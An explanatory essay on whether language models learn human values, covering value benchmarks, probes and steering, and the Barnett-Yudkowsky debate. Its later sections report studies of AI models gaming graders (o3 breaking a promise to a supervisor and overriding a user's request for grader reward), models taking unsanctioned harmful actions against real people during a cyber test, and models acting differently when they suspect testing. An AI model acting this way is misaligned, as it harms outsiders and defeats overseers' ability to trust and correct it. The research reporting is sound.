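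People seldom write down what everyone already knows. In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out that "murdered" appears far more often than "blinked" in a large collection of web text, although blinking is far more common. Similarly, few people have written that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom. A model can often infer such preferences from what people write about stings and fear, but not from how often people state them.

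### How far people's conduct differs from their words

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of open hostility toward Chinese people. Only one of 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses turned them away. He later wrote to ask the same businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not. The person who answered may not have been the one who served the couple, but the study shows that people can behave better than they say they would, not only worse.

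A 1995 review of 88 studies by Stephen Kraus found an average correlation of 0.38 between people's attitudes and their later behavior, which means attitudes accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in behavior. Insincerity explains only part of the gap between what people say they value and what they do. Someone who cares about the environment can still fly to her sister's wedding because she cares about her sister more, and someone who means to vote can forget.

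A correlation of 0.38 is also well above zero, so what people say is evidence of what they care about. Even hypocrisy provides some evidence, since Batson's students would have had no reason to flip the coin if nobody cared about fairness. False praise for a friend's bad cake suggests that the speaker cares about the friend. A model that learned when people lie, and to whom, would have learned a good deal about what they value.

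People also acquire many of their values through talk. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) write in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* that people usually learn what dignity is by discussing stories, myths and personal examples in which someone's dignity was violated, and debating how to interpret them. A language model trains on more such discussions than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a child also feels hurt when someone insults her, and sees whether her parents act on the values they teach.

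### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

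Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which a system can learn from text. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got useless answers, but current models give sensible ones. People have written a lot about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus heard only two islanders. Sensible answers do not refute the argument, however, because Bender and Koller argued that a system could answer well in familiar cases without understanding anything.

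The argument seems weaker for values than for bears. People promise, blame and forgive largely in words, so text contains some of this conduct as well as descriptions of it. A model is more likely to miss how much people care, since anyone can write that honesty matters more than money without ever giving up money to be honest.

### Separating a value from its surface

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn a person's values or matters of style that accompany them. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that had learned what the patient cares about would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned only the coincidence would recommend more family doctors.

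In the training phase, a model reads a prompt containing 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who might always prefer an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The model's parameters don't change. The test phase swaps the styles, and the model has to predict whether the same user will choose the informal system that avoids harm or the formal one that is fair. The benchmark's score, the Deep Value Generalization Rate, is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the style. Random guessing would give 0.50.

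Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on about 105,000 such questions. The average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below chance. Larger models did slightly worse overall, though not in every family. Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, but the larger version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.40 and the smaller one 0.34. Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. Reasoning step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because the models' reasoning often focused on style.

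The benchmark measures which explanation a model favors when the examples fit both equally well. Some people do choose by style, so predicting the formal system is not unreasonable, and a low rate does not simply mean that the model makes many errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that comparisons between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

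Even when the instructions explicitly asked the models to follow the deeper value, the average rose only to 0.33. But when the researchers told the models which values the options expressed, the models matched options to values very accurately. The difficulty therefore seems to be in inferring the value behind someone's choices, which value learning requires. People also matched options to values well, but they too knew the values in advance, so the study does not show how people would do on the benchmark itself.

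### The circle of values

Schwartz's theory also predicts how values relate to each other. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, people who prize independence also tend to prize novelty and care less about conformity.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' answers follow the same pattern. The researchers gave six models a standard questionnaire that measures 19 values with 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important to take care of those close to them. The models rated how similar they were to each person from 1 to 6. The researchers ran the questionnaire 300 times with each of several prompts, calculated how the values correlated across runs, and drew a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together.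 They then compared each map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the sum of squared distances between the model and human maps for four of the models, so lower numbers mean a more human pattern.

| Model | Plain questionnaire | Answer as a named person | Answer as a person with one stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
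| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With the plain questionnaire, the models did not reproduce the human pattern. GPT-4 ranked caring for loved ones 18th of the 19 values, although people rank it first. The results in the last column are much closer to the human map. For these, the prompt asked the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value, such as protecting the natural environment. Although each prompt mentioned only one value, the models also gave high scores to values near it on the circle and lower scores to distant ones.

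The models had therefore learned which values tend to occur together in people, but used this knowledge only when the prompt described a person with a particular value. This is a less serious failing than it sounds, because a model that has learned about many different people has no obvious person to answer as when asked what "you" are like.

The more serious limitation is that the human map also consists of questionnaire answers. If people consistently exaggerate their kindness, a model could match the map by learning to exaggerate in the same way. The test shows that models can reproduce the structure of what people say about their values, which may differ from the structure of the values themselves.

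### Cases that never mention the value

Khamassi and colleagues ran an early test of whether models recognize values that a prompt doesn't name. Between September 2023 and early 2024, they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot three questions that mentioned dignity explicitly, such as whether a policeman violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off a sidewalk in nineteenth-century South Africa. All three answered every question well.

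The chatbots usually failed on four other scenarios. In one, a wealthy family on a picnic finds that one of its canopy's four poles is missing, so its two servants take turns holding up the corner. The question was how often the servants should switch. ChatGPT and Copilot proposed schedules, such as every 15 to 30 minutes, without objecting that the family was using a person as a pole. Both had just explained why Kant thought it wrong to treat people merely as tools. Gemini objected on some attempts and proposed a schedule on another.

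These results come from chatbots in early 2024, and some of the scenarios tested other abilities. One depended on noticing that a power cut had spoiled a frozen fish, and another on avoiding a well-known statistical trap. Reasonable people could also disagree about whether the servants' dignity was at stake. But later work has continued to focus on the contrast between explaining a principle and noticing when it applies.

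### Imitation without competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Models can perform well by imitation because their training data includes most published moral dilemmas and people's comments on them.

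The roadmap proposes three kinds of test:

- New dilemmas that a model cannot have seen and whose expected answer is hard to guess. One example involves artificial insemination and a tangled set of family relationships.
- The same dilemma in different words and formats. Earlier research had found that models sometimes gave opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
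- Controlled changes to the details, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

The roadmap also calls for tests specific to different cultures, because norms vary around the world. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of its authors, does not think current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

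Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Discerning What Matters*. On standard moral vignettes, which usually include only relevant details, the models did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers mixed in irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. They also compare predicting moral judgments to predicting people's arithmetic mistakes, which is a different skill from doing arithmetic. Most evaluations have concentrated on predicting judgments, which is easier. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers and found that they put too much weight on whether a model reaches the right verdict and too little on its reasoning.

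Moral competence is different from knowing what people value. A model could understand that a lie will hurt a husband and still have poor moral judgment. But the same method can test predictions about people. If a model's forecast of how hurt he will be changes with the day of the week, or stays the same when the lie is meant to hide a surprise party for him, the forecast depends on something other than what he cares about.

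### Probes and interventions

Behavioral tests cannot directly show what happens inside a model. Researchers need a different kind of experiment to test each of the three conditions an internal representation must meet: it carries information, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

They usually test for information with a linear probe. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

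score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. For example, if there are three activations, with x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.5, 1, 2) and b = 0.1, the score is 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. To build a probe for kindness, a researcher collects activations from many passages, labels each passage by how kind the people in it are, and adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. If the probe also works on new passages, the activations contain information about kindness, or about something correlated with it.

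A probe alone is weak evidence of a representation, for three reasons. First, the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding something the model had already computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on labels they had assigned to words at random. A small neural network probe did almost as well on these labels as on real parts of speech, though a linear probe did much worse on the random labels. Second, the probe may have picked up a feature that accompanies kindness in its training passages, such as a gentle tone. Third, the information it finds may not affect what the model does next.

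An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher changes the activations while the model is running, often by adding a multiple of the probe's weights, and observes whether the output changes as expected:

x′ = x + αw

With α = 1, the activations in the example become (2.5, 0, 2.5), and the probe's score rises from 1.1 to 6.35. Changing activations this way is called steering. If raising the kindness score makes a model more likely to predict that a receptionist will return a wallet, the direction w affects the forecast. Researchers also need to try pushes of the same size in random directions, since a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network.

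A researcher can show that a model's state can misrepresent by finding cases where it is wrong. Suppose a receptionist is brusque but kind, the state represents her as unkind, and the model wrongly predicts that she will keep a wallet she finds. If correcting the state also corrects the prediction, then the model uses the state as information about her.

### Values and emotions inside models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, in six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The training passages discussed each value in the abstract, but the probes also detected the values in stories that never named them, such as one in which children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probes worked best in the models' middle layers.

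Steering along a probe's direction changed the models' judgments of whether a story involved the value and their choices between two actions. It had no clear effect on their judgments about abstract passages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract passages, which left little room for change. For the stories, the researchers had removed cases in which a model's initial judgment was too one-sided.

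The labels are a bigger problem because they came from GPT-4o, which rated every word of the training passages by how much it brought the value to mind. The probes therefore learned to find whatever GPT-4o associates with equality. Other advanced models' judgments of the stories matched the probes' results, but those models also learned these associations from text.

The way researchers prompt a model can also affect what they find. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared values that models express spontaneously with values they express on instruction. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they averaged the activations behind answers that expressed it and subtracted the average for answers that did not. This gave one direction for spontaneous answers, v₁, and another for answers given after an instruction to prioritize the value, v₂. To isolate what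 was unique to the spontaneous direction, they removed the part it shared with the other:

v₁ − (v₁ · v₂ / v₂ · v₂) v₂

The two directions overlapped, and both changed the values that models expressed. Directions found with English text also worked in other languages, which suggests that they depend on more than particular words. But the part unique to the instructed answers made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in tasks such as translation. If a researcher told a model to value tradition and took the whole resulting direction to represent tradition, that direction would also include a general tendency to follow instructions.

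Successful steering does not show that a direction captures the value's meaning either. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) used Schwartz's circle to check whether directions do. With 20 values evenly spaced around the circle, the directions for two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(18° × k). That gives 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. The table shows the correlation between these predictions and the similarities of directions found by three steering methods in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, before and after chatbot training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

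| Directions | After pretraining | After chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Same, after separating the activations into simpler features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Direction optimized to produce the desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The optimized directions changed answers about the target value about as well as the others, but their correlations with the circle were not statistically significant. They also had less predictable side effects. With the other methods, strengthening one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones, as the theory predicts. The other methods kept their advantage when the researchers paraphrased all the questions and answers, and when they grouped moral concerns according to a different theory.

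The higher correlations after pretraining are evidence that learning to predict text gives a model some of the structure of human values, and that later training weakens it. But even the best correlation is only 0.51. Since psychologists confirmed the circle largely with questionnaires, a direction that fits it could reflect only how people describe their values.

The most detailed study of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), concerns emotions, which are close to values because people feel strongly about what they care about. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions responded to situations that never named the emotion. For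 example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, activation along these directions changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

Sofroniew and colleagues then asked the model to choose between 64 activities in every possible pairing and rated each activity on the Elo scale used to compare chess players. Adding the direction for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual scale, this means the model would choose the activity 77 percent of the time over one that was previously rated equal. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. The directions therefore affect the preferences the model reports for itself, as well as its predictions about characters.

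*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues in reply that animal emotions reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's states only modulate its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) objects that human text already contains rich relations among concepts such as fear and shame. A model uses these concepts to predict text, so changing them will change what it writes, whether or not it has learned anything beyond the concepts. This objection applies equally to values.

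That objection is correct about steering, but to have learned human values, the model needs states that track what particular people care about, not feelings of its own. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than continuously tracking any one person's feelings. The model can use earlier points in the text to determine who felt what. A state for honesty might likewise be active whenever honesty is the topic, including when a thief is boasting about being honest.

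### A test that would tell them apart

To find out whether a model's internal state represents a value or talk about that value, researchers need examples of people whose words don't match their values. The table describes four receptionists. Evidence of what each one cares about comes from a sacrifice that nobody else would notice, such as driving back to a shop to return $20 that the cashier gave her by mistake.

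| | What she says about honesty | What she does about the $20 | State for the value | State for the talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Praises it often | Returns it | High | High |
| Beth | Praises it often | Keeps it | Low | High |
| Carla | Mocks it | Returns it | High | Low |
| Dana | Mocks it | Keeps it | Low | Low |

Stories about Ana and Dana alone can't distinguish the two kinds of state, because both would respond identically. With stories about all four people, researchers could look for one direction that separates Ana and Carla from Beth and Dana, and another that separates Ana and Beth from Carla and Dana. The stories would need closely matched wording. *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, which looks for the model components that produce emotional expression, takes a similar precaution by keeping emotion words out of its input texts.

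The researchers would then have the model predict what each woman will do with a lost wallet when nobody is watching, and what she will say about honesty in an interview. If the first direction represents the value, strengthening it in the story about Beth should make the model predict that she will return the wallet, but should have little effect on its prediction of what she will say. Strengthening the second direction in the story about Carla should do the reverse. If every direction that changed the predictions about the wallet also changed those about the interview, the model would probably be using one state for both.

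The model should also update on new evidence. If the story reveals only on its last page that Carla returned the money, the state for the value should start low, lead to a wrong forecast, and then rise. An even better test would use real people who had answered a survey before receiving a lost wallet, since invented receptionists behave as writers expect them to.

Even this test uses conduct to judge what someone values, so it would group Nora, the smoker who says she wants to quit, with Beth. If Nora paid for a box that locks her cigarettes away until morning, the researchers could count that as better evidence of what she values than her smoking. But that would also be a normative assumption, and they would have to make it before labeling her story.

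## Knowing what people value and being guided by it

Suppose researchers found a state inside a language model that tracked what each receptionist cared about as well as what she said. The argument from prediction to values would still need its last step, that a system that represents human values is guided by them or that developers can readily make it so.

A con artist can know what someone values without being guided by it. He phones Gloria, a retired teacher, and pretends to be her grandson's lawyer. He says the grandson is in jail and will stay there all weekend unless she sends $5,000 today. He knows she loves her grandson more than her savings. He also knows she is proud of keeping secrets, so he adds that the boy begged her not to tell his parents. Gloria's daughter knows the same things about her, and uses them to warn her about such calls without making her feel foolish.

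The con artist's choices depend on Gloria's values as much as her daughter's choices do. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will pay if he tells her about the jail, and a 10 percent chance if he invents a tax debt of the same size. He expects to make $3,000 from the jail story and $500 from the tax story, so he chooses the jail story. If she cared more about obeying the law than about her family, he would choose the tax story. Every choice a system makes can therefore depend on people's values without the system being guided by them. To be guided by Gloria's values, a system must treat her valuing an outcome as a reason to bring it about. The con artist uses her values only to predict whether she will pay.

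The difference shows only when helping Gloria and taking her money require different actions. A con artist might drive her to the doctor for months to win her trust, and he would look like a devoted friend until he asked for the money.

### When a prediction becomes an action

A chess program uses values in two separate ways. It predicts its opponent's replies by assuming that the opponent wants to win, and it chooses its own moves to prevent that. A programmer could make it help the opponent by reversing a sign in the part that chooses moves, without changing what it predicts.

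A pretrained language model has no obvious part that chooses actions. It assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and other software picks one. But developers can connect that software to an email account. If the model then continues a story about a receptionist who finds a wallet, and writes her message to the owner, the software can send it. This turns the prediction into an action guided by the receptionist's values.

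The same model can continue a story about the con artist and write a persuasive phone call. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a pretrained model should not be confused with the characters it produces. Janus compared the model to the rules of the Game of Life, and a character to a glider that moves across the grid under those rules. On this view, a character can have goals that the model does not.

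In a related 2023 paper in *Nature*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a chatbot can say it has thought of an object and answer the player's questions without having settled on one. If the player gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Its values could be unsettled in the same way. An hour of polite conversation is consistent with both an honest assistant and a flatterer who will lie when the truth becomes awkward.

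Chatbot training makes one character, a helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. It is hard to say whether the model then has the assistant's values or only predicts what such an assistant would write. The answer may make little difference to the people affected. Shanahan and his colleagues point out that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending money will get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role. The answer matters more for predicting what the model will do next, because an unfamiliar situation might bring out a different character.

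### Barnett's challenge to the older case for AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were arguing long before chatbots that advanced AI would be very hard to align. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person's mother is trapped in a burning building. The person wishes for her to be far from the building's center, and a machine grants the wish by throwing her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody would think to list.

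Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence against part of this case. He separated the problem of specifying a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of making a powerful AI care about maximizing that function. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, so he expected that developers would soon be able to use a model's ratings of outcomes as this function.

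Barnett thought MIRI's researchers had underestimated how easily people could get a usable statement of human values from an AI. An AI that understands what people want might lie about it or say nothing, whereas people can get an answer from GPT-4 by asking. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the researchers had expected AI never to understand them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting values into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder because there was more to get right. He wrote that better predictions help only as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

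Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" argued that programmers must make an AI care about safety before it becomes too powerful to control. MIRI pointed out in a research agenda that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not then give up contraception. Similarly, an AI could work out what its makers intended without being guided by it.

But in 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", by which he meant conveying concepts such as "good" that no set of examples fully captures. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett also reads Bensinger's essay differently.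 The genie in it cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote down, and ignores only what they meant by it.

Barnett is right that these texts treat specifying values as a serious problem in its own right. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. But this does not imply that the whole problem is much easier, since Soares had long said that most of it was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all".

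Much of the later discussion was about how useful GPT-4's judgments were. One participant summarized Barnett's view as being that a program can now include a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic objected that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and would not solve the problem either. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system making the decision.

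Another objection was that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Suppose it once took 1,000 bits of instructions to specify human values and 990 to specify "whatever people will approve of", and a better model reduces these to 20 and 10. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, training is still 1,024 times as likely to produce the approval goal as human values. On this argument, Barnett would have to show that human values have become easier to specify relative to the alternatives.

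The two sides also meant different things by human values. Barnett meant roughly the judgments people give when asked, while MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want if they knew and reflected much more. GPT-4 could come close to the judgments people give without offering much guidance about what they would want after that reflection.

### How anyone could tell the difference

During the dispute, one participant asked Yudkowsky how he knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not hold them, and what he would expect to observe if he was wrong. Training a model to predict text does not determine what structures form inside it. The participant argued that if further training makes a chatbot flatter people less, that is evidence about how well developers can control its motives.

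A defender of Yudkowsky's view answers that calling a model a predictor describes what it outputs but doesn't explain why. He would ascribe preferences to a detailed simulation of a human brain, but doubts that current models are similar enough to a brain. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but thinks it more likely that its training generalized in the natural way, as one might expect in a person.

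People who believe that a model does care also have to answer the participant's question. Months of helpful conversation are consistent with both views, just as either a friend or a con artist might spend months driving Gloria to the doctor. Researchers need situations in which the two views predict different behavior.

### Choosing between the grader and the user

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) created such situations. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader can score a model's work. The model might learn to do what users and developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want.

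The researchers gave models false beliefs on which these parties disagreed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python programming language, while users or developers prefer ordinary loops. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

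grader gap = rate when only the grader wants them − rate when only the other party wants them

If the rates were 80 and 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. With only one copy, the researchers could not have ruled out that the model used comprehensions more just because it had read about them. They put the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or recognize it as a test.

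They applied this method to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gap changed much less when the choice was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the accompanying paper, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

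| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that it valued keeping promises.

In another test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of the model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It had understood the request, so knowing more about what the user wanted would not have helped.

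These versions of o3 were unfinished, so the chatbots people use may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues also measure only whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, not why. A model could seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated characters.

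Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before that model acted, this time in a simulation where it could not affect anyone. In the summary of its earlier work, they added facts indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let it continue or asked it about what it was going to do. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue, it went ahead in every run they observed, even after 16 additions.

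Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

As with Ben and the anchovies, an observer can explain the behavior by what Mythos 5 wanted or by what it believed. Mythos 5 may have cared about harming people but believed at the time that nobody real was involved. Or it may have been guided mainly by the goal of finishing the task, and adopted whatever belief allowed it to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues favor the second explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that it was simulated. Honest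 mistakes should sometimes have supported the conclusion that it was real. Mythos 5 also made such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise attributes the July incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

When the researchers added to the 16 facts an explicit instruction not to proceed, Mythos 5 went ahead in only three of 25 runs. The instruction changed its conduct far more than evidence that proceeding would hurt someone, as one would expect if the model were guided more by instructions than by concern for the people affected. This result comes from one model in one situation.

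People also do things they judge to be wrong, and we don't conclude that they have no values. Mythos 5 could be weak-willed in roughly the way Nora may be about smoking. But its answers show that a model can recognize harm when asked about it and still not act on that judgment during a long task.

### Whether training can make judgments guide conduct

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios with similar opportunities to act against outsiders. The table shows how often each model completed the last stage of the unsanctioned action, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

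| Model | Reached the last stage | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
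| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the obstacles had been smaller. Claude models released after Mythos 5 rarely or never reached the last stage and mostly cited harm or the limits of their task. We would expect this pattern if training had made their judgments guide their conduct.

However, those newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may have held back because they cared about the outsiders, or because they believed the test rewarded holding back, much as the late version of o3 kept its promises. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell which explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of runs the model stated that the results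 of its actions were fabricated.

There is better evidence that training can determine whose wishes a model follows. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. Training can also produce the opposite of what developers want. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained a version of the same model to cheat on tests, and that version had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

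These experiments used preferences about programming style, which are much simpler than concern for a stranger, but Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure other tendencies that are hard to study when models recognize tests. Researchers could train two copies of a newer Claude model, one on documents stating that graders reward care for outsiders and the other on documents stating that they don't. If both copies still refused to harm a stranger, that would be much stronger evidence that the stranger's interests were guiding them.

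## Taking human values from a pretrained model

An AI system that managed money for Gloria, the retired teacher, would need to know what she cares about. Its developers could try to get this from a pretrained language model by asking the model, training a scoring system on top of it, looking for her values in its internal activity, or having it simulate what she would want after careful reflection. The table shows what each method requires and what it would give developers if the model had learned only how people act or only how they talk about values.

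| Route | What the model must have learned | Result if it learned only behavior | Result if it learned only value talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for judgments | What people value, in a form its answers report | Advice to do what people like Gloria usually do | The advice people would give aloud |
| Training a reward model | Concepts that let ratings of some cases carry over to others | High scores for whatever is common | High scores for whatever sounds good |
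| Reading activations | A separate internal state for values | A state that tracks habits | A state that tracks praise and blame |
| Simulating reflection | How values shape conclusions that nobody has yet reached | Her present habits, continued | A typical story about someone who reflects |

Whichever route they take, the developers still have to make the system act on what they find.

### Asking for judgments

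The simplest method is to describe a plan to the model and ask whether Gloria would want it. If developers want only the judgments people would give when asked, they just need the argument's first premise to be true, that the model predicts people accurately. To learn what Gloria values, they also need the model to represent her values and its answers to reflect that representation.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines a language model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. It says yes when asked if it is now completely honest, and when asked for an important insight, it says that all problems come from the questioner's outgroup. Developers could train it on a list of answers they believe are correct, but if some are wrong, the training rewards saying what people believe. Even if all of them are right, a truthful model and one that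 repeats what people believe would both give those answers.

Suppose Gloria, a grandmother, wants to leave her savings to the school where she taught, but has told nobody. Most people would say that a grandmother should leave her money to her family. A model that had learned how people talk about values would give the same advice, and anyone who checked the answer against common opinion would approve it.

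### Training a reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which gives probabilities for tokens, with one that gives a single score. People then compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores to fit their choices. The usual formula is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where r is the score. If answer a scores 2 points more than answer b, the formula gives an 88 percent chance that a rater prefers a. The finished model can score answers that nobody has rated.

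This approach can work even if the model does not represent human values. Pretraining only has to give the model concepts that group cases roughly as people do, so that a rating of one case is evidence about similar ones.

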